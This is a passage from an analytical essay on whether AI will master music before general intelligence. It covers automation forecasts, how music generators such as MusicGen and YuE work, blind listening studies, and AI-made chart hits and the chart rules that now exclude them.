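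Tsvi's objection still limits how long before creative mastery AGI could arrive. If AI research does depend on rare conceptual leaps, a machine's dull symphonies and its lack of important scientific ideas might have the same cause, and AGI could not arrive until someone fixed that problem. But both writers were arguing about conceptual originality in general, so neither shows that composing music draws on the same ability.

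### General methods and hand-built expertise

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This helps for a while, but then a general method that uses more computing power overtakes those programs. One of his examples was chess, where Deep Blue had won mainly by search.

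Music has followed a similar path. EMI depended on Cope's own analysis of style, while today's generators learn from huge collections of recordings. A forecaster might extend this pattern and expect specialized systems to fall short of mastering music, and a general system to master it eventually as a by-product of its other abilities.

But Sutton compared methods, and Suno's advantage over a general model is its focus on music. A company can apply a general learning method to one subject, so his lesson gives no reason to expect Suno to lose to a chatbot. Suno would lose only if learning about other subjects made a model better at music. This is probably true of lyrics, since a model that has read widely should write better ones. *Why I Want to Teach AGI Music* reports that teaching a language model to read and write scores did no obvious damage to its general language ability, so a laboratory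 might be able to add music to a general model without giving up much else.

The same author warns against relying on model size. When a small model shows "no sign of life", training a much larger version usually makes the failure more expensive. Sutton's lesson also doesn't include a timeline. Even if general systems always eventually overtake specialized ones, the specialized ones could master music first.

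### How long the gap would last

A general intelligence should be able to learn music, so mastery of music might come soon after AGI. The forum post *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* calls it "myopic" to assume that AI will become superhuman at coding and mathematics and stop there. According to the post, AI could not write working code until 2021 and has written it autonomously only since 2025. The systems that progressed from short snippets to independent work in those four years were not AGI. However, programming had heavy investment and clear feedback, so systems of the same general ability might take longer to learn music.

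If AGI arrives through automated AI research, the gap between general intelligence and creative mastery could be even shorter. A system that can do the work of an AI lab's engineers can presumably do the work of the engineers at Suno, and could build a better music model in whatever time the computing takes. It could also study every surviving score, recording, review and chart.

New music needs new listeners, and they listen at human speed. This is a small obstacle for songs but a serious one for long fiction, though how much it matters also depends on the standard. If a system needed a million fresh comparisons between pairs of three-minute songs, the listening would take 100,000 hours, which a thousand people working full time could finish in two and a half weeks. For novels that take ten hours each to read, the same thousand people would need about ten years. The million is only an illustration,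 but the novels would take two hundred times as long as the songs for any number of comparisons.

Developers can save listening time by training a preference model on people's choices and using it to score new work. The model is least reliable for work unlike its training examples, which is the work that matters for originality. Extra listeners would not help much with such work either. If the test is whether other artists take up a new style, each round of feedback takes years, however many people are involved.

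An AGI might need far less feedback than the calculations above imply. Mozart did not need a million ratings, but human composers can test a phrase on themselves, and their own reactions are a fair guide to other people's. A machine without such reactions would need an accurate model of human listeners. If it could form one from what people have already written and recorded, the gap between general intelligence and creative mastery might last only months. Otherwise, it would have to keep asking people for feedback.

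Creative work also requires someone to want it. Axios suggests that AI may never be truly creative because it has no impulse to play, impress its peers or leave a mark on the world. An AGI that companies used for research and accounting might write nothing of interest for years because nobody had asked it to.

### Whether a machine without music is general

One could object that a system without creative mastery would not be an AGI. This follows directly from definitions of AGI that cover every task, but *Why I Want to Teach AGI Music* gives a more interesting reason, arguing that people need music "at both weddings and funerals" and that a machine that cannot understand why has an incomplete model of the human world.

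The objection is persuasive about understanding. A system that could not see why mourners sing would probably also misjudge grieving customers, voters and patients, which would make it less general under almost any definition. But most adults understand why people need a requiem, and hardly any could write a great one. Many good music critics can explain what a funeral hymn does for a congregation but would write forgettable hymns themselves, and the same might be true of a machine.

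This order can also become true by definition. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, note that AI systems have reached human or even superhuman performance in several domains, while the debate over whether they are creative depends heavily on how people define and test creativity. Someone who believes that only a being with human experience can be creative will always conclude that AGI came first, however good AI music becomes. Altman expects audiences to care about who made a work, which would not be evidence that machines lacked skill. He told Cowen that AI would reach the 10, "and you won't care", because people care that a person wrote the poem. He compared this with chess, where the best players still want to beat one another although machines play far better.

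## The view that creative work is automated early

The two views described so far treat great music as hard for machines, either because it requires a whole mind or because developers have no easy way to train for it. Others think much creative work is comparatively easy to automate, for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. If they are right, a machine's ability to write good songs is little help in predicting when machines will run companies or do research. This view became popular after 2022. Before then, the usual expectation was that creative work would be automated late.

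### Creativity as a bottleneck

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, gave the older expectation its best-known form. They argued that engineers with enough data could already automate almost any task outside three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They then estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations:

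1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations about which they felt confident. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not.
2. They described every occupation with nine ratings from O\*NET, a database of jobs developed for the US Department of Labor. Three ratings concerned manual work, four concerned social skills, and two, "originality" and "fine arts", concerned creativity.
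3. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to calculate a probability for all 702.

Frey and Osborne rated artistic occupations among the safest from automation. They put the probability at 1.5% for music directors and composers, 3.8% for writers and authors, 4.2% for fine artists, and 7.4% for musicians and singers, compared with 48% for computer programmers. They expected computers to take over most transport, office and production work first. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on dexterity, and creative and social work would be automated last. The Conversation's *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013) used this forecast to advise workers to hone their creative and social skills, because machines would not catch up for "quite a while".

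The figure for composers is less informative than its decimal place suggests. Frey and Osborne had not labelled any of these four artistic occupations. Their classifier gave the occupations low probabilities because their O\*NET ratings resembled those of jobs the researchers had labelled as safe. When Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled jobs and tested it on the other half, it scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that their judgements were consistent, but they could have been consistently wrong about what machines would learn to do.

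They knew of Cope's EMI and wrote that "generating novelty is not particularly difficult". They still thought creativity was hard to automate, mainly because it is difficult to state what people value clearly enough to put it into a program, especially since those values change over time and differ between cultures.

### The reversed order

Sam Altman held a similar view in 2014, when he ran the startup fund Y Combinator. Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, quotes him as saying at a conference that computers were "nowhere near" being good at cases that called for empathy, creativity or judgement. At the same conference in 2023, he said that creativity had been "easier for AI than people thought".

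The Decoder reports that in an April 2022 post about OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Sam Altman recalled that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and "maybe someday" creative work. He wrote that it now seemed to be happening in the opposite order. *SAM ALTMAN* (Ivanov, 2023) transcribes a later version, in which he put programming and other difficult cognitive work just before creative work in the order people had expected.

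An exact reversal of that longer list would put creative work first, programming second and physical work last. This order implies two things, that AI affects creative work before physical work and before other difficult mental work. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

### What measures of exposure show

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated which jobs language models could affect. They called a task "exposed" if a model could at least halve the time a person needed for it without lowering the quality. Their main score gave full weight to tasks that a chatbot could speed up alone and half weight to tasks that needed additional software. The five occupations that human raters scored highest appear below, beside the 2013 estimates.

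| Occupation | Probability of full automation (2013) | Exposure to language models (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84.4% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 80.6% |
| Animal scientists | 6.1% | 77.8% |

On a stricter measure that counted only what a chatbot could do alone, poets, lyricists and creative writers scored 68.8%, the third-highest figure. Manual work had almost no exposure.

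The table shows how far expectations about writing had moved in ten years, but it does not refute Frey and Osborne, because the two columns measure different things. Computers could halve the time that most of a writer's tasks take and still be very unlikely to do all of them. The 2023 scores were also judgements rather than observations. The raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which may help explain the high score for animal scientists.

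*GPTs are GPTs* gives little support to the second part of Altman's reversal. On its broadest measure, human raters rated mathematicians and tax preparers 100% exposed, the same as writers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) lists average exposures of 0.875 for creative writers, 0.941 for programmers and 0.069 for construction and extraction workers. But its highest scores match the ones GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues, so it does not look like an independent check.

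*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from the first nine months of 2024. Each occupation's score depended on whether people used the chatbot for that occupation's activities, how often the chatbot completed the task, and how much of the activity it could handle. Media and communication workers, the group that includes writers, scored 0.38, the highest of any group. Mathematical occupations scored 0.32 and computer occupations 0.29. Art and design workers scored 0.20, the same as people who serve food and drink, and the group that includes musicians scored 0.16. Construction trades scored 0.07.

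The view that creative work is automated early therefore fits writing much better than it fits art or music. But Copilot was mainly a text chatbot and generated images poorly, so its low score for musicians is weak evidence of what a dedicated music generator could do.

Studies of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude differ on whether writing or programming ranks first. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* found that writers and media professionals' share of Claude use was 12 times their share of employment, the highest ratio of any major group. In March 2026 Anthropic instead measured the share of a job's tasks for which people were already using Claude, giving more weight to tasks that Claude did by itself, and programmers ranked first at 75%. Both results can be true, since a small profession can use a chatbot heavily for its size while programmers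 hand over more of their job.

Finishing a whole project is a harder test than speeding up a task. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in graphic design, video, audio, architecture, data analysis and other fields. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the share of projects on which the best agents did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Progress was fast, but the agents still fell short on about five projects in six, so AI had not yet automated most commissioned digital work, much of it creative, to a standard that clients would accept. Because the total combines creative work with other kinds, it does not show which kind is easier to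 automate.

### Why creative work might be easy for machines

One explanation comes from Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could do well at intelligence tests and board games but lacked the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. He thought evolution had refined these skills for so long that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and it feels hard because people are bad at it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

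This explains why physical work might be automated last. Music generators also avoid the physical part of music, since they can produce the sound of a violin without playing one. But the paradox does not imply that art will be automated before mathematics or programming, which also feel hard and involve no physical work. It is also unclear whether composing is one of the newer skills. Making up melodies may be recent, but the emotional responses that melodies evoke could be very old.

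A second explanation is that people have published enormous amounts of text, images and recorded music for models to learn from, whereas nobody has recorded the hand movements of millions of plumbers. Frey and Osborne thought that data could overcome almost any obstacle, but they exempted creativity because they assumed that someone would have to specify creative values. Developers found that they could skip much of this step, because a model trained on a million songs learns many of the patterns that listeners like without anyone writing them down. However, the same argument applies to programming, since a great deal of code is public. It also applies poorly to originality, because a model cannot be trained on examples of a style that does not exist yet.

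Creative work also tolerates errors that would ruin a program or a bridge. If a program has 100 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole program works only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), assuming the errors are independent. A song with one weak bar in 100 still works as a song, and listeners may even like an odd note.

Error tolerance gives creative work a smaller advantage over programming than it seems, because an AI agent, like a programmer, can run a program, find the errors and fix them. Some creative work also tolerates fewer errors than a short song does. A detective novel fails if the murderer was in another country at the time of the murder, and music for a film scene must end when the scene does. Error tolerance is therefore a good reason to expect competent songs and pictures early, but a weaker reason to expect good novels early.

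### Making many and keeping one

The last explanation is that a user can generate many versions and keep the best. If one generated song in 50 is good, the chance of getting at least one good song in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A generator that produces mostly bad songs can therefore still usually supply a good one, provided someone can recognize it.

The attempts also have to be independent, but songs from one model may share the same faults. Suppose that half of all prompts never lead to a good song, while the other half lead to one 4% of the time. The average is still one in 50, but a user who makes all 100 attempts with one prompt has only about a 49% chance of success. If the model cannot write a certain kind of music, more attempts will not help.

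The condition about recognition is even more demanding. If a generator produces an average of two good songs per 100, a listener who accepts 90% of good songs and 10% of the others would accept 1.8 good songs and 9.8 others on average, so fewer than one in six of the accepted songs would be good. With the same generator, a better listener who accepts 90% of good songs but only 1% of the others would end up with a selection that is about 65% good.

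A person who chooses a song in this way deserves some of the credit for it. We credit photographers for picking one frame out of hundreds, although the camera made the image. But photographers also decide where to point the camera, whereas the notes of the song come from the generator, so the person who picks a song has done less. One way to divide the credit would be to give the same generator to experienced producers and to beginners and have listeners compare their selections blind. If the beginners' songs were just as good, most of the skill would lie in the generator.

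Making many attempts is compatible with musical skill, since human composers also discard most of their ideas. But composers do the discarding themselves. A machine that did the same with a preference model would have more of the composer's skill, at least for songs that sell or pass a blind test, though originality would still depend on human judges.

Frey and Osborne were partly right. They said that producing novelty was easy and knowing what is valuable was hard. Generators have made producing novelty much easier, but people often still have to judge what is valuable. Altman's post on DALL-E 2 similarly suggests that a lack of good ideas, rather than of particular skills, will hold people back. But Frey and Osborne were wrong to expect this difficulty to protect nearly all creative work, because much of it needs only a judgement that any client can make.

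### Attention as the scarce good

Coleman's forum post argued that even if machines can already make good songs cheaply, they have not disrupted the music industry because attention is scarce. A reply gave the example of *Super Eurobeat*, a series of 250 CDs in a single genre of dance music. The series contains about 3,000 songs, and the commenter estimated that hearing each once would take more than a year of ordinary listening. The commenter said that the difficulty was finding the songs worth hearing, and that recommendation programs had not helped.

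Selection is also limited by listening time. A producer looking for one hit can easily spend five hours listening to 100 three-minute songs. But if many producers do this, the public has more finished songs to choose from and no more hours to hear them. Songs that are easy to generate still have to be selected, and their number makes selection harder for everyone who chooses after the producers.

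If machine music has changed the industry little, the cause could be listeners' limited attention or music that is not very good, so a forecaster cannot infer much about AI's ability from the state of the industry. Employment is a similarly poor guide. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that cash machines automated a central task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to open. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, although it found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those jobs.

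Background music would be a better test of whether machine music is as good as Coleman believes. Someone who needs a track for a training video wants one that is adequate and cheap, and it doesn't have to compete with famous singers for an audience. If Coleman is right, composers who supply such tracks should lose work well before stars do. If they kept their customers even though machine tracks were cheaper and legally safe to use, that would be evidence that the machines were still worse at the job.

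## How machines learn music and how good the results are

All three views make claims about what machines can do in music, so it matters how good machine music already is. Blind listening tests, music charts and expert opinion provide some evidence, which is easier to interpret after a rough explanation of how song generators work.

### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called samples, that trace the shape of a sound wave. CD-quality sound uses 44,100 samples a second, so a three-minute song has about 7.9 million in each channel. A model could try to predict these one at a time, but to repeat a tune from the first verse, it would have to look back across several million samples, most of which describe details too brief to hear as music.

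Developers therefore compress the sound first. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, by Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, describes the design of MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023. MusicGen compresses sound with two neural networks trained together. An encoder turns each second of sound into 50 frames, and a decoder turns the frames back into sound that should be as close to the original as possible.

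Each frame consists of four tokens. A token is the number of an entry in a fixed list, and MusicGen has four lists of 2,048 entries each. The first token describes the frame roughly, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. Suppose a frame were the number 7.3. If the first list contained 0, 5 and 10, the nearest entry would be 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second list contained −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry to that error would be 2, which leaves only 0.3. Real frames are more complicated, but the four lists can describe about 17.6 trillion (2,048^4) different frames.

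| Three minutes of sound, one channel | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Samples at CD quality (44,100 a second) | 7,938,000 |
| Samples at MusicGen's own rate (32,000 a second) | 5,760,000 |
| Tokens (50 frames a second, four tokens each) | 36,000 |

The decoder has to rebuild 640 samples from each frame, so it fills in a lot of plausible detail. This can leave regular traces in the sound that people rarely notice but software can detect.

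### Predicting tokens or removing noise

MusicGen is autoregressive, meaning it predicts new tokens from earlier ones. During training, it receives part of a recording and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and is then adjusted to make the actual next token more probable. To generate music, it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Users can make the draw more random, which produces more surprising music but also more mistakes.

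Generating 36,000 tokens one at a time would be slow, so at each step MusicGen predicts the first token of a new frame, the second of the previous frame, the third of the frame before that, and the fourth of the one before that. Three minutes of music then takes 9,003 steps.

Other generators use diffusion. Developers add random noise to recordings, usually in compressed form, and train a network to estimate the noise. To make a song, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until music is left, so all parts of the passage take shape together. In a related method, flow matching, a network learns which direction leads from noise towards music. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) includes tracks from ten generators that between them use all of these methods. Two of the ten, Suno and Udio, are closed commercial systems, so outsiders know much less about how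 they work.

A user also needs some control over the result. Developers pair the training recordings with descriptions and sometimes lyrics, and the model learns which sounds tend to go with "sad piano ballad" or with a particular word. Many generators then exaggerate the effect of the request. They calculate one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combine them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

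If w is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction for that prompt. MusicGen uses 3, so a token that scores 1.0 without the prompt and 1.5 with it gets a guided score of 2.5. A higher w makes songs follow their prompts more closely, but it also makes songs from the same prompt more alike, so it is poorly suited to finding something new.

### Tuning on what listeners prefer

A model that has only learned to predict recordings will imitate dull music as readily as good music, so developers also use preference models. Listeners choose between two songs made from the same prompt, and the preference model learns to give each song a score, s, that fits their choices:

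probability that a listener prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When two songs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring song's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers then adjust the generator to produce songs with higher scores. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the generator could otherwise drift towards strange sounds that the preference model scores too highly.

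*MusicRL* (Cideron et al., 2024), from Google, tuned a music generator with 300,000 comparisons from users of an earlier one, MusicLM. Listeners preferred the tuned versions. Sound quality and faithfulness to the prompt explained only part of their preferences, so the users' choices also reflected aspects of musical taste that the researchers had not specified.

This supports Altman's suggestion that a model can learn from people who recognize good work but cannot produce it. Learning this way helps little with originality, though, because a style that a few composers loved but most users disliked would score badly.

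### Keeping a song together

If a chorus first appears 45 seconds into a song and returns at two minutes 30, the two are 105 seconds apart, which is 21,000 tokens at MusicGen's rate or about 4.6 million samples of uncompressed audio. When a model compares every element with every earlier one, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so reducing a three-minute song from 7.9 million samples to 36,000 tokens cuts the comparisons by a factor of nearly 50,000.

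Compression makes long songs possible but does not give a model the ability to structure them. Copet and colleagues trained MusicGen on 30-second extracts, from which it could learn how one bar follows another but not how a chorus returns after two minutes. Users can extend a piece by feeding the end of each output back in as the start of the next, but the first chorus will no longer be in the model's input long before the second is due. Hofstadter heard a similar weakness in EMI, whose imitations of Bach made sense for only a few seconds at a time.

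YuE, an open model that Yuan, Lin and colleagues released in 2025, generates songs of up to five minutes from lyrics. At each moment it predicts separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment, because encoding them together tends to lose the words when the accompaniment is loud. It also divides the song into labelled sections, such as verse and chorus, and places each section's lyrics directly before its sound, so the model doesn't have to look back thousands of tokens to find the next line. A smaller model then fills in the finer detail of the sound. In ACE-Step v1.5, the free 2026 model that Sound Machines praised, a language model plans the song, including its sections and lyrics, and a diffusion model turns the plan into sound.

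These methods suit pop songs, whose sections have names and usually come in a familiar order. They should help less with a symphony that gradually transforms a theme. Twenty minutes of music would be 240,000 tokens at MusicGen's rate, and a model would have far fewer symphonies than pop songs to learn from.

### What the 97% figure means

In the best-known listening test, the research firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer in October 2025. Respondents heard three tracks, two machine-made and one human, and had to say which were entirely AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% "couldn't tell the difference".

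O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that respondents failed unless they labelled all three tracks correctly, so a person who got two right still failed. Someone who flipped a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, and so would fail 87.5% of the time. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly everyone was fooled by every track.

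Guessing does not fully explain the result either. It would have produced a pass rate of 12.5%, but only 3% of respondents passed, and with 9,000 people that gap is too large to be chance. Perhaps many listeners noticed a difference between the tracks but drew the wrong conclusion. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. It may have sounded odd to people used to modern production. Or many respondents may have given all three tracks the same label, which could never be right. Deezer's announcement doesn't give results for each track, so we can't tell from it which explanation is better.

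O'Brien obtained the tracks and played them to ten people. One got all three right, and 43% of the 30 judgments were correct, which is a little worse than guessing but easily within the range of luck for so few judgments. Several people told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and wrongly answered that it was real.

The survey is therefore good evidence that most people could not reliably label these three tracks, but much weaker evidence about machine music in general. A different choice of two AI songs and one human song might have produced a very different figure.

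### Tests with more songs

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used a wider selection of songs in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit up to February 2025 with songs by independent artists from a collection assembled in 2019, before Suno existed. Each participant heard four pairs, each with one song of each kind, and could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI-generated, or that they could not tell.

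The researchers used a fifth pair to check whether people were paying attention. It consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song that began with an announcement that it was not human. Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept the 308 who knew the Beethoven, answered that pair correctly and had heard none of the other songs before.

Each participant judged four pairs of songs, two paired at random and two paired because they sounded very similar. When participants named one song as the machine's, they were right 53% of the time on the random pairs, not significantly better than guessing. On the similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. These figures exclude the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "cannot tell", all of which were wrong. Counting every answer, participants were right 34% of the time.

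Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that machine music is easier to recognize when the two songs in a pair are similar. This is plausible because when the songs share a style, a listener can concentrate on a strange voice or an odd recording. But the random pairs drew on only five AI songs, and the similar pairs used a separate selection of ten, which may simply have been easier to spot. When the researchers' main statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between pairs, the evidence for an effect of similarity became weak (p = 0.10).

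In the same model, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music. So the general public may mistake machine songs for human ones while musicians still recognize many of them. The human songs were also a modest standard, since they came from independent artists rather than stars. The study suggests that many Suno songs from 2023 to 2025 could pass for ordinary independent recordings, and later models may do better. Scientific American described the study as a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

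In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, published in *Frontiers in Psychology*, Chang and Jing (2026) tested whether listeners could tell how a melody had been composed. One of the two researchers, a composer, had built a small melody generator from the tunes of 16 of his own vocal works. Seventy-one people with musical training heard 18 short melodies and judged whether each was human, machine-made or a collaboration. They correctly identified 45.3% of the human melodies, compared with about 33% expected from guessing, and did about as well as guessing on the rest.

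This test leaves out the singing and studio sound that reveal many songs as machine-made, and without them even trained listeners had few clues. But the test used short melodies from a program that imitates one composer, who kept adjusting its rules by ear, so it doesn't show that trained listeners would fail to identify full machine-made songs.

### Quality, feeling and audible faults

A song can be easy to identify as machine-made and still be rated above human songs. In blind comparisons reported in *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners, mostly university students, ranked music from Riffusion and Udio above human songs on sound quality and other features. The ratings use the Elo system, as in chess, where the gap between two scores predicts how often each side wins. Riffusion scored 1,106 and human songs 1,033, so on the usual scale listeners would prefer Riffusion about 60% of the time.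 One set of Suno songs scored 902, so listeners would prefer human songs to those about 68% of the time.

How human AI music sounds therefore depends heavily on the program that generated it. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who knew nothing about the tracks' origin similarly gave 38 Suno songs an average score of 3.64 for how human they sounded, but gave 38 Stable Audio tracks only 2.88. Claims about whether people can recognize "AI music" mean little unless they specify the program and the year.

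The type of music matters too. Longreads' *ai is coming for music too* (2025) reports that colleagues of the journalist James O'Donnell averaged 46% on an informal newsroom quiz covering 12 genres, and did especially badly with instrumental music. *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music* found that listeners recognized grief about equally well in Suno's music and in human music, but recognized rage, ecstasy and terror better in the human pieces. The study suggests that intense emotions require faster changes and stronger contrasts, which may be harder for current generators to produce.

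Liu and colleagues list faults that recur in machine music, including chord progressions that do not suit the style and passages that no performer could physically play. They also found regular patterns in the sound's frequencies, which arise when a decoder expands compressed music. A forecaster can learn something about machines' musical understanding from the unplayable passages, because a human arranger would know that a violinist has only four fingers for the strings. The frequency patterns are a flaw in the recording and have almost nothing to do with composing, so a detector that relied on them could flag even an excellent piece as machine-made.

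### The first AI hits

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by Breaking Rust, reached No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* reports that no human singer is credited for the vocals. The credited songwriter, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, is otherwise known only from another AI music project. Breaking Rust has not said that it used AI, and outsiders can't tell whether Taylor wrote the words, chose among hundreds of generated songs or did neither.

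"I Run", by the British duo Haven, came close to the Hot 100 in the same year. The newsletter writer Brooks recounts that its distinctive vocal came from Suno and that the singer Jorja Smith complained that it sounded like her. Spotify and other services then removed the track, so its failure to chart had nothing to do with its quality. Brooks does not make clear how much of the rest of the track Haven's two members made themselves.

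In April 2026, "Celebrate Me", an R&B song by an AI artist named IngaRose, reached No. 1 on iTunes in the United States and worldwide. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) relied on a post by the entertainment account Pop Base and did not identify the person behind IngaRose or say how many copies had sold. How much a human contributed to the song is unknown.

"Rubberz" then reached the main American chart and climbed to No. 58 by August 2026. How much of the song a human made is disputed. The producer Medasin argued that the program Treblo had generated all of it, and pointed out that the name of one of the rapper Fenix Flexin's early audio files included Treblo's former name. Stereogum ran the song through Treblo's detection tool, which classed it as very likely Treblo's work. The company claims that the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. Fenix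 Flexin eventually admitted that AI had played a part but, as Complex reports, insisted that it had nothing to do with the recording.

Brooks tried Treblo and found that entering the rapper's name produced the same voice as on "Rubberz" and very similar lyrics. He thought the short spoken interjections were probably real but that the rest began with a typed prompt. If he is right, people supplied the artist's name and voice, the idea, the choice of which result to release, and the promotion. He also notes that artists gain almost nothing by admitting they use AI. Their accounts are therefore likely to exaggerate what people did.

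No AI-generated song appears to have entered the American Top 40 by mid-October 2026, and news reports gave no higher peak for "Rubberz". Elsewhere, whether one has charted that high depends on the chart and on how much human work an AI-generated song may contain. "The Adult I Dreamed Of", with lyrics by its two producers, went to No. 1 on Korea's Melon in November. In Australia, Josh Fawaz made a dance version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums. My Modern Met's *Australia Bans Fully AI-Generated Music From Its Official Song Charts* (2026) puts it at No. 2 on a Top 20 chart of Australian singles, whereas Digital Trends' *Australia's music charts just banned AI made songs* puts it at No. 2 "overall". Either way, the tune and words were decades old, so the song shows what AI can do with vocals and drums rather than with composition.

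### Why charts measure skill poorly

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to separate the roles of luck and merit in making a hit song. In their Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, more than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so each song had eight separate chances to become a hit.

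When visitors could see the counts, popular songs became even more popular, and different songs came first in different worlds. The songs that did best among people who saw no counts rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another.

A place on the Hot 100 therefore suggests that "Rubberz" is not among the worst songs by its listeners' standards, but we can conclude little else about its quality. Failure to chart would also be weak evidence of poor quality, because a machine-written song as good as a typical No. 1 could easily miss the chart.

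A single hit is even less informative when a generator makes so many songs. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) reports, citing a company document, that Suno generates 7 million songs a day, which would be more than 2.5 billion a year. Among that many songs, people could find a handful of hits even if the generator rarely produced a good one.

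Some charts also require very few sales. According to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026), about a thousand sales are enough to appear on the country sales chart that Breaking Rust topped. The Hot 100 combines streaming, radio and sales. In the week to 8 October 2026, Taylor Swift's No. 1 single had 17.4 million US streams, a radio audience of 26.1 million and 142,000 sales, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Taylor Swifts Patient Zero Spends Second Week at No. 1* (2026). Reaching No. 58 on the Hot 100 is a much greater achievement than leading the country sales chart.

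Fraud is another problem. When it announced its survey, Deezer said it received 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of new uploads, but that they attracted only about 0.5% of streams. It judged up to 70% of those streams to be fraudulent, often generated by programs that play tracks to collect royalties. If 70% were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up about 0.15% of all streams. Deezer removes these tracks from its recommendations, which partly explains their small audience. The fraud figure covers all AI tracks on the service, so it is not evidence of fraud behind any particular hit. Billboard's data supplier, Luminate, also removes suspicious streams and sales before it calculates the charts.

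Curiosity and disapproval also affect the charts. In Deezer's survey, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip one. Months of argument about whether "Rubberz" was AI-generated may have brought it listeners who would have ignored the same song by an unknown band.

### Chart rules and hidden composition

Chart organizers have begun to exclude AI songs, so charts are becoming a worse guide to what machines can do. In January 2026 the Swedish branch of IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, barred a song by the AI artist Jacub because it was mainly AI-generated. On 30 July IFPI applied new conditions to the charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. Khaleej Times' *Should AI-powered songs rank on music charts* (2026) lists them:

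- The AI service must be lawful and properly authorized.
- The recording must be "substantially human-made".
- There must be no concern that anyone has manipulated streams or the chart.

Australia followed in August. The Straits Times' *Australia bans AI-generated songs from top music charts* (2026) reports that the country's charts now exclude recordings in which AI generated all or most of the creative elements, but still accept those in which it played a supporting role. Forecasters waiting for AI to top these charts may therefore never see it happen, however good or popular its songs become.

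The rules are also hard to apply to composition. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece by Steve Canfield, points out that a generated performance leaves traces in the sound, which Deezer's detector can find and which Billboard uses to identify AI tracks. A generated chord progression played by a human band leaves no such traces. Jacub's team defended their song by saying that human songwriters had guided it, a claim no detector can check. The record industry's new labelling system doesn't cover lyrics or composition.

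Charts may already contain machine-written songs that nobody has identified. Brooks says that skilled producers commonly generate material and then replace the risky parts with their own playing or singing. The known AI hits are mostly those in which the machine sang. Songwriting is probably more interesting than singing for the question of AGI, but charts provide the least evidence about it.

### Is any of it original?

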